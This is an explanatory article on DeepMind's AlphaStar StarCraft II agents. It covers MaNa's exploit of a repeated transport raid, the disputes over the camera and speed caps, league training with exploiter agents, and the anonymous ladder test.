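The December agents could see more at once than a person can. A human player sees one part of the map at a time through a movable window, the *camera*. These agents received a list of all visible units anywhere on the map, as if zoomed all the way out, though fog still hid whatever their own side couldn't see. They also got a clear signal for each invisible enemy unit in view, while a person has to notice the unit's faint shimmer.

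### The raid that kept coming back

For the live game, DeepMind used a new agent that had to move a camera and could act only on what was on its screen. It had trained this way for seven days. GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* puts its experience at about 20 years of play, compared with 200 for the earlier agents, although 200 was the most any agent had.

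AlphaStar started better, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*. It raided MaNa's workers with *oracles*, fast flying units that attack ground targets. Spectators thought it had the larger income and army by the middle of the game. Its army was mostly *stalkers*, mobile walkers that can shoot ground and air targets. MaNa was building *immortals*, slow, heavily armoured walkers that normally beat stalkers easily.

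MaNa then loaded a few immortals into a *warp prism*, a flying transport, and dropped them in AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its whole army round to meet them. The transport picked the immortals up and flew out of reach, and the army set off again. When the transport returned, the army turned back again.

MaNa gave up very little by raiding, because the transport could fly over obstacles while the stalkers had to march. AlphaStar could not attack with its larger army while that army was walking back and forth. This gave MaNa time, which he needed more than anything else, and he used it to build more immortals and research upgrades that made his units stronger. When he finally attacked, AlphaStar still had mostly basic units without upgrades, and he destroyed them.

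A competent human would have left a few stalkers at home to shoot at the transport and attacked with the rest. AlphaStar could also have built a *phoenix*, a fast fighter that shoots down flying units and could have caught the transport with the immortals inside. It already had the building that makes phoenixes, but spectators noticed that it kept using it to make oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. One spectator thought that a professional who took over AlphaStar's position after eight minutes would have won easily.

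### The camera

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind took away one of its superhuman advantages. Korzekwa also suspects that the camera was one of the main causes of the loss. The live agent could no longer see everything at once, so it had to remember what was happening elsewhere. It seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces.

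DeepMind played down the importance of the camera. It had trained two new agents for a week, one with the camera and one with the whole-map view, and both passed 7,000 points on its internal rating. Forum readers estimated from DeepMind's chart that the camera agent was rated about 200 points lower. If a 1,000-point lead gives a 99% chance of winning, a 200-point lead gives about 71%. An agent that would beat MaNa 90% of the time with the whole-map view would then still beat him almost 80% of the time with the camera.

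But DeepMind computed these ratings from games between agents. If no agent in the league used raids like MaNa's, responding badly to them would not lower an agent's rating.

The way AlphaStar lost is also evidence against the camera being the only cause. AlphaStar reacted each time the transport appeared, so it had evidently noticed the raid. A narrow view explains why a player would miss a raid, but it less easily explains why a player would notice one and make the same bad response every time. The camera might still have encouraged that response, because a program that must move its view to control a second group of units has a reason to keep its army together.

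### Seven days of training

Korzekwa also suspects that short training was a main cause of the live agent's loss. It had trained for half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and about as long as those that beat TLO. In training, the agents that TLO faced lost 94% of their games against the ones that MaNa faced in December.

That comparison probably exaggerates the handicap. The agents that TLO faced had trained as the league developed, partly against weak early opponents. The live agent trained against a league that already contained stronger opponents, and DeepMind's ratings suggest that it improved a lot in a week.

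More days of training would have helped against the raid only if some opponent in the league used it. David Silver, the project's other leader, answered questions from the public the next day with DeepMind's team and both players. He thought MaNa had found a weakness, but could not tell whether it came from the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents the agent had met.

### What the league may not have shown it

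Korzekwa's third explanation is that AlphaStar had easily exploitable flaws all along. Nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any agent in the league raided as MaNa did. Vinyals said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a program needs opponents that attack early, attack late, expand quickly or drop units into its base from the side. He said ordinary self-play finds only some of these strategies.

DeepMind had designed the league to provide such variety. It gave some agents extra rewards, such as two points instead of one for a win in which they built at least one *disruptor*, a unit whose shots damage everything in a small area. A reward like this changes what an agent builds, but it does not teach the agent to land units, leave without fighting and come back, which works only if the opponent overreacts. The whole-map view may have made such raids even rarer, because opponents that could watch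 every part of the map at once were harder to distract. If so, the camera agent was the most vulnerable to raids but learned from a league that seldom used them. This is a guess, since DeepMind did not publish how often its agents made drops.

AlphaStar may also have been weak in long games. Its training games averaged about ten minutes, and one spectator thought it ran out of ideas after about nine. It kept building basic units when a human player would have moved on to more advanced ones. MaNa called this stubbornness its worst trait.

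In principle, the agent could have used its memory of the transport's earlier visits to predict the next one. But its training had finished, so the game could not change how it responded to what it remembered. Vinyals listed adapting to new opponents, instead of playing with a frozen network, among the problems he wanted to work on next.

### What MaNa had learned

MaNa could adapt between matches. He said he had not known what to expect in December. When he saw AlphaStar building many gateways, which produce basic units, and very little technology, he feared an attack that would end the game within a minute, so he defended too much and neglected his economy. He realised only later that AlphaStar never committed everything to an attack and always kept an economy to fall back on.

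Fortune (2019) reprinted a tweet defending MaNa's play in December. Its writer said it was very difficult to face an unfamiliar opponent that plays nothing like a human. MaNa told DeepMind that the matches had shown him how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

By January MaNa had seen five agents and had practised one of their habits, building more workers than professionals thought useful. He did this in the live game and thought it worked well. The agent he faced was new, so he could not just repeat an answer to an earlier one, but he could use what the agents had in common. His preparation explains how he found the weakness, which must have come from the agent's training.

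### How much speed had decided the earlier games

Stalkers normally lose to immortals, yet in the fourth December game AlphaStar's stalkers beat MaNa's immortals. AlphaStar attacked from three sides at once and moved individual stalkers out of danger just in time. Players argued that no human could do this and that AlphaStar had won through speed rather than strategy.

DeepMind's figures seemed to rule out speed as the reason AlphaStar won. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. GamesBeat quotes Silver as concluding that AlphaStar was winning by doing something smarter than clicking fast. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either man's.

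DeepMind did limit the program's speed, and ignored any action above these caps:

| Period | Cap, in actions per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

These caps allow 50 actions in one second if the program does nothing for the other four. DeepMind took the numbers from human statistics, but people reach such speeds mostly with actions that achieve little. Korzekwa found that MaNa had the higher five-second peak in their second game, at 615 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably decided the game.

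Korzekwa then measured peak speeds in 15 games between professionals. The players usually reached 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar's peak was almost 500 or higher in every win over MaNa, and its clicks never missed. The human range is approximate, because Korzekwa is not an expert player and had to judge by eye when a player was mainly fighting, but the gap is large enough to support his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the match. Vinyals later accepted that the cap was probably a bit too high.

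MaNa also credited AlphaStar's wins to its control of units, because it won whenever the two armies were about equal in size. DeepMind's post attributes the wins to better decisions, because the camera agent was rated almost as highly. That rating does not prove this, since the camera agent played other agents under the same generous speed limits.

The dispute matters for the live game because good control can make up for a poor choice of units. In December AlphaStar could build stalkers against immortals and still win. In January, spectators thought it controlled them noticeably worse, perhaps because it could no longer fight on several screens at once. The camera restriction therefore explains the lost final battle better than it explains the marching back and forth that gave MaNa time to prepare.

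### Whether the December agents had the same weakness

The best evidence that they did comes from TLO, who had played five agents and watched the recordings of the rest. He said that the agents often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid and handled several tasks at once less well than he had expected. He also thought that they paid too little attention to ramps and narrow passages, and that their choice of units was a weakness. However, he said this after the live game and did not specify in which games he had seen the overreaction.

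According to a spectator who studied the recording of the fifth December game, however, AlphaStar attacked early from a building hidden near MaNa's base and used a phoenix to stop him from getting any use out of his transport. At least one agent could therefore deal with a transport, though it did so during its own attack and not in a long defensive game. The ten agents that played in December were separate networks, and what that agent had learned did not help the one that played in January.

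The December agents may never have been properly tested for this weakness, because MaNa spent those games preparing for attacks that he thought would end the game, and a player in that position is unlikely to send his best units away on raids. A strong player could have repeated the January raid against the December agents. If they had split their armies, the likelier cause of the weakness would be the camera or the new agent's training. If they had all turned back, the cause would be what the whole league had learned. DeepMind reported no such test. Its next version trained in a league that included agents willing to lose games to expose weaknesses, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*.

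## AlphaStar's league training and its games on the public ladder

After MaNa's win in January 2019, DeepMind rebuilt AlphaStar's league around agents trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. That summer the finished program played 90 games against people on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking system, and won 61 of them. Its opponents did not know they were facing a program, so they could not study it and prepare for a rematch.

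### Agents that look for weaknesses

In ordinary self-play, every agent tries to win as many games as it can. DeepMind points out that human players often practise differently. A player may ask a friend to try a particular strategy, and a helpful friend picks one that exposes the player's flaws, even if it would lose to everyone else. In the new league, *exploiter agents* played the friend's role by trying to expose flaws in other agents.

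DeepMind trained 12 agents, four for each race, at the same time for 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues describe three kinds of agent, which differ mainly in the opponents they train against.

| Kind of agent | Number | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset after saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Each other and all saved copies | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
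| League exploiters | 6 | All saved copies | After beating every copy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

A step is one decision by an agent. The saved copies stop learning but stay in the league as opponents, and by the end there were almost 900 of them. A reset returns an exploiter to a network that imitates human players, so it has to find a new weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that no copy in the league can beat. Those strategies may be easy to beat in other ways, since no exploiter trains specifically against the league exploiters.

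A newly reset exploiter would lose almost every game to a main agent with weeks of training, and it would learn very little from those losses. A main exploiter that wins fewer than 20% of its games can therefore practise against older copies of the main agents that are closer to its level.

Each network trained on about 50,000 steps a second, so a main exploiter had at most about a day to find a weakness before its next reset. Its saved copy then became one of the main agents' training opponents. With the one-on-one Dota 2 bot, a professional had to find the weakness and engineers had to add the early wand to the training games by hand. AlphaStar's league automated both steps, but only for weaknesses that an agent could learn to exploit in about a day.

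### Choosing opponents by how often they win

A saved exploiter is useful only if the main agents play it often. With 900 copies and an equal chance of playing each, a main agent would meet a particular exploiter in about one game in 900. DeepMind instead gave each copy a weight of

(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the main agent's chance of beating it, and p sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. A copy that the agent always beats has a weight of zero.

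If p is 2, and a main agent wins 95% of its games against each of 899 copies but only 10% against one exploiter, each copy has a weight of 0.0025 and the exploiter has a weight of 0.81. The copies' weights add up to about 2.25, so the agent plays the exploiter in about 26% of these games. That share falls as the agent learns to beat the exploiter.

Main agents played half of their games against opponents chosen this way, 35% in ordinary self-play, and 15% against strong past exploiters and old opponents they could no longer beat.

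To test these choices, the researchers trained main agents without exploiters and varied only the method of choosing opponents. The last column shows the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it beat least often, averaged over the training run.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
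| Past versions, hard ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play and the mixed method produced almost equal ratings, but an agent trained only against its latest version typically lost more than half of its games against at least one older version of itself.

### Why human games anchor the strategies

Each agent first learned to predict the actions of human players in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%. The researchers then trained it on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. After this imitation training alone, the agent ranked above 84% of human players on Battle.net.

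The researchers also summarised each recorded game as a strategy, listing the first 20 buildings and units the player made and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point. During league training, a main agent often received one of these summaries and extra reward for following it. Training also penalised all agents when their actions became too unlike those of the imitating network.

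Without these measures, an agent abandons strategies that are hard to learn, such as using air units. DeepMind adds that the problem compounds, because as the agent gets better with the type of army it uses most, other types look even worse by comparison.

The results with less human data were poor. A bot that never acts has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent has 418.

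| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| Imitation, then training against other agents | 1,020 |
| Also the penalty for unhuman actions | 1,400 |
| Also rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Human games keep the training distribution close to what people do, which is useful for a program that will face people, but they help less with strategies that people rarely use. The summaries also describe what a player builds, not how the player uses it. A game in which a transport raids the enemy base repeatedly could have the same summary as one in which it drops its units once. An exploiter could still discover repeated raids, since every exploiter starts by imitating human players, who use transports, but the rewards would not encourage it to look for them.

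Some human habits survived AlphaStar's training even though they were of no use to it. One forum commenter who had watched the recordings noticed AlphaStar destroying small objects on the ground near its base. People do this to avoid clicking on the objects by accident during a fight, a mistake AlphaStar never makes.

### How much the exploiters helped

To measure what the exploiters added, Vinyals and colleagues trained three small leagues. The first had only main agents, the second added main exploiters, and the third included both kinds of exploiter.

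| League | Rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

*Relative population performance* measures how exploitable a group of agents is when it plays another group. Each group uses the mixture of its own agents that is hardest to exploit, and the measure is the first group's expected score, so 50% is an even match. A group scores badly if the other group has a strategy that none of its own agents can counter.

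The main agents' rating rose by 284 points, so by the researchers' formulas the strongest version would win roughly seven games in ten against the weakest. The score for exploitability rose tenfold. Exploiters therefore did much more to close gaps in the league than to raise average strength, as DeepMind had intended.

These experiments used one map and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games, and each agent trained for 10 billion steps, roughly a twentieth of the full run. The agents used to measure the ratings included early copies from the full league, 20 of which were league exploiters. A small league with its own exploiters may have had an advantage against those 20, because it had trained against similar opponents.

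The exploitability score also measures a whole league, including its exploiters. The league scores well against a strategy if any of its agents can counter it, even if the main agent cannot. A person on the ladder faced a single main agent, so the 62% does not measure how easily the person could exploit that agent.

The main exploiters became less successful against the main agents as training went on. The researchers also tested the main agents against 17 agents that each followed a fixed strategy, such as an early attack with *cannons* (defensive buildings placed next to the enemy base) or early flying units. The main agents beat a growing share of these over the 44 days without having trained against them, which is evidence of the middle grade of repair, where variations are stopped as well as known exploits. However, the researchers had thought of these strategies, and programs rather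 than people carried them out.

The finished league still contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three agents beat the next in at least 70% of games. Among the Protoss agents, the researchers counted about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 made up only of main agents.

### The anonymous test

The conditions were stricter than in January. Every agent now had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who had lost 5–0 in December 2018, advised DeepMind on these limits and judged them fair. He also co-wrote the paper.

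AlphaStar still received information that people have to look for. It got the type, owner and exact position of every visible enemy unit outside its camera view, whereas a person may overlook a dot on the small overview map. Its Protoss agent averaged 187 effective actions a minute, compared with 165 for its human opponents. Its bursts of actions were slower than theirs, but human bursts contain many easy actions, as MaNa's did.

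A looser speed limit would not have made AlphaStar stronger. In the small experiments, the agent was rated 1,540 with the actual limit, 1,411 with a limit twice as high and 1,392 with none. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents spend more of their training on controlling units and less on learning varied strategies.

Blizzard and DeepMind announced the test on 10 July 2019. Players on the European server could opt in, and most did. AlphaStar played anonymously, and the matchmaking system picked opponents of similar strength. It played only on the four maps it had trained on, because Blizzard had recently changed the others. Unfamiliar maps might have caused trouble for a network trained on so few.

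DeepMind tested three versions of AlphaStar for each race. The version trained only to imitate people played 30 games per race, the version from day 27 of league training played 60, and the final version from day 44 played 30. The table shows the final version's results.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg | Rating | Share of players below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
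| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

The claim that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players refers to the roughly 90,000 people active enough on the European server to have a rank. About 180 of them would be above that mark. The Protoss agent would have ranked about 60th and the Zerg agent a little below 200th.

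TLO's rating, based on 200 recent games, was about 6,336. By Blizzard's rating formula, he would have an 81% chance of beating the Zerg agent and a 54% chance of beating the Protoss agent. By the same formula, luck could easily shift a rating based on 30 games by 130 to 150 points either way, so the difference between the Terran and Zerg agents' ratings may be due to chance.

The ladder results indicate that AlphaStar was better than nearly everyone who plays StarCraft II, but some professionals were probably better than all three of its agents. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, went further, telling Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game so soon.

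### The 29 losses

The final agents lost 29 games: five with Protoss, 12 with Terran and 12 with Zerg. DeepMind published recordings of every game, but neither its announcement nor the paper sorts the losses by cause. Most available explanations come from players who watched the recordings and wrote about them on forums.

The most specific claims concern baiting. In a thread that franzji (2019) started on the StarCraft site TL.net, a player called BronzeKnee wrote that AlphaStar struggled against attacks from several directions, and that an opponent could lure it into the same trap again because it didn't adjust during a game. His example was the longest game between the Terran agent and a Zerg player. According to a fuller description of that game on the same site, the agent controlled its units very well but chased small groups of enemy units and left one of its bases undefended.

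This sounds a lot like MaNa's win, in which AlphaStar's whole army kept turning back to meet the same small raid. But it is only one game out of 29, and BronzeKnee picked it because it supported his view. A player of similar strength would also lose some games to traps. To show that the blind spot had survived, someone would have to count how often opponents raided or baited the agent across all 90 games, and compare the results with games in which they did not.

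The professionals who knew AlphaStar best noticed something similar, but described it more mildly. TLO said that when he did several things at once, the agent with the camera did not always catch all of them. He considered this fair, since people have the same problem. MaNa said that as a professional he could still see some of AlphaStar's weaknesses, but did not name any. Neither man said he had tried the January raid on the final agents, and DeepMind reported no such test.

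AlphaStar may sometimes have reacted late because, each time it acted, it also decided how long to wait before looking at the game again. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds. A long wait could explain a slow response to a raid, but not a response that is wrong every time.

There is even less evidence about early hidden attacks. BronzeKnee guaranteed that he could beat AlphaStar with one, but he didn't report having done so. The league was better preparation for such attacks than January's agents had received, since exploiters tend to find quick, risky strategies, and at least one of the 17 held-back strategies was of this kind. Other forum members thought that the agents were poor at blocking the entrance to their base with buildings, answering large air armies, and changing to more advanced units late in the game. These complaints are plausible for a program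 that trained mostly on games of about ten minutes, but nobody said how many games it lost because of these weaknesses.

AlphaStar's ratings give some indirect evidence about its blind spots. If ordinary players could easily stumble on a winning trick, AlphaStar would lose to weaker opponents more often than its rating predicts. Vinyals and colleagues found that its results followed the rating formula closely, as people's results do. But it met few weak opponents and played only 30 games per race, so a trick that only a few people knew could have gone unnoticed.

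### BlizzCon and the games against Serral

In early November 2019, just after DeepMind published its results, visitors to Blizzard's convention, BlizzCon, could play against AlphaStar. According to the newsletter article *Take That, Humans!*, players lined up to play and lost. The article doesn't give the number of games, so the event can't be compared with the 2017 event where visitors beat the Dota 2 bot.

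The most interesting opponent was Serral, a professional who was among the best players in the world. Reports of his result come from forums. One commenter in franzji's thread wrote that AlphaStar won 4–1 in Zerg-versus-Zerg games and linked to posts by TLO, but another insisted that one side played Protoss. In a thread on Blizzard's forum, *Trap vs Serral Finals Dreamhack last chance*, a commenter wrote that AlphaStar had beaten Serral 3–0 with Protoss.

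Both scores could be right if Serral played five games, lost all three against the Protoss agent and split the other two, but that is a guess. Neither thread describes how he won a game. AlphaStar won more games than Serral in both accounts, and the reference to TLO makes 4–1 the better-supported score.

One forum member said that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his usual keys. A professional's speed depends heavily on both, so even a confirmed 4–1 result would be weak evidence that AlphaStar was the stronger player. It would also be weak evidence about whether players could exploit AlphaStar, since five games at a convention leave hardly any time to look for a weakness.

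According to a viewer, TLO also said on stage that AlphaStar had become more patient, and that it played more strategically when its control of units was weaker. If the report is accurate, his impression matches the experiments with speed limits.

### What strangers could not find out

DeepMind changed agents after every game in December 2018, which effectively erased what TLO was learning about his opponent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind’s AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder*. The final agents in the ladder test no longer changed between games, but people still could not learn their habits. Someone who lost to AlphaStar did not know that the opponent was a fixed program, and the matchmaking system then gave them a different opponent.

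Korzekwa describes players trying to work out whether they had met AlphaStar and posting recordings of suspicious games. Its identity leaked after 50 games in the day-27 test, and DeepMind stopped that test while the rating was still rising. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, partly so that players wouldn't recognise AlphaStar.

Anonymity was a sensible choice for measuring average strength. If opponents had known they were playing AlphaStar, some would have copied a trick from a forum and others would have played strangely out of curiosity, making the rating less meaningful. But anonymity also meant that nobody could test AlphaStar's exploitability by playing it repeatedly.

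The small number of games also makes a weakness easy to miss. If one opponent in 100 used a strategy that always beat the Zerg agent, there would be about a 74% chance that nobody used it in 30 games.

Opponents' unfamiliarity with AlphaStar's play may also have helped it. Diego Schwimer, a professional who plays as Kelazhur and advised the project, called its style "unimaginably unusual". People facing it for the first time had to work out what it was doing while they played. MaNa had learned a lot from seeing five earlier agents, but few opponents on the ladder had that advantage.

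### What came after AlphaStar

DeepMind treated the ladder result as the end of the challenge. Silver said the lab might stop there rather than try to match the very best players. DeepMind released the recordings, a description of the network and simplified code for the training method, but not the trained agents. Outsiders could therefore watch the losses but could not try the same strategy against the same opponent, so no one could test for the highest grade of repair, where people try again and fail.

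*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists studies from 2020, 2021 and 2024 that improved on AlphaStar's league training. It also notes that using three types of agent greatly increases the computation needed for training. DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once for each of its 12 agents, which few other groups had the resources to do.

With less computing power, a league's exploiters may not have time to become strong enough to threaten the main agent. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft II program whose exploiters trained for between 77 million and 153 million steps before the system determined what happened to them next. The upper limit is about a thirteenth of the 2 billion steps that AlphaStar's league exploiters could use. An exploiter that restarts from human imitation each time would probably still be too weak when its training ended.

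The developers of TStarBot-X therefore added new kinds of exploiter. Some had fewer strategies to explore, and others could continue from an earlier exploiter's training instead of starting again. A saved exploiter usually won less and less against the main agent, because the main agent learned to counter it by playing it repeatedly. The main agent also benefited from the greater variety, compared with one trained in the developers' own copy of AlphaStar's league.

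This is evidence that the method can fix weaknesses that its own exploiters find, even with less computation. It does not show how TStarBot-X would do against people who knew they were playing a program and could try the same raid repeatedly.
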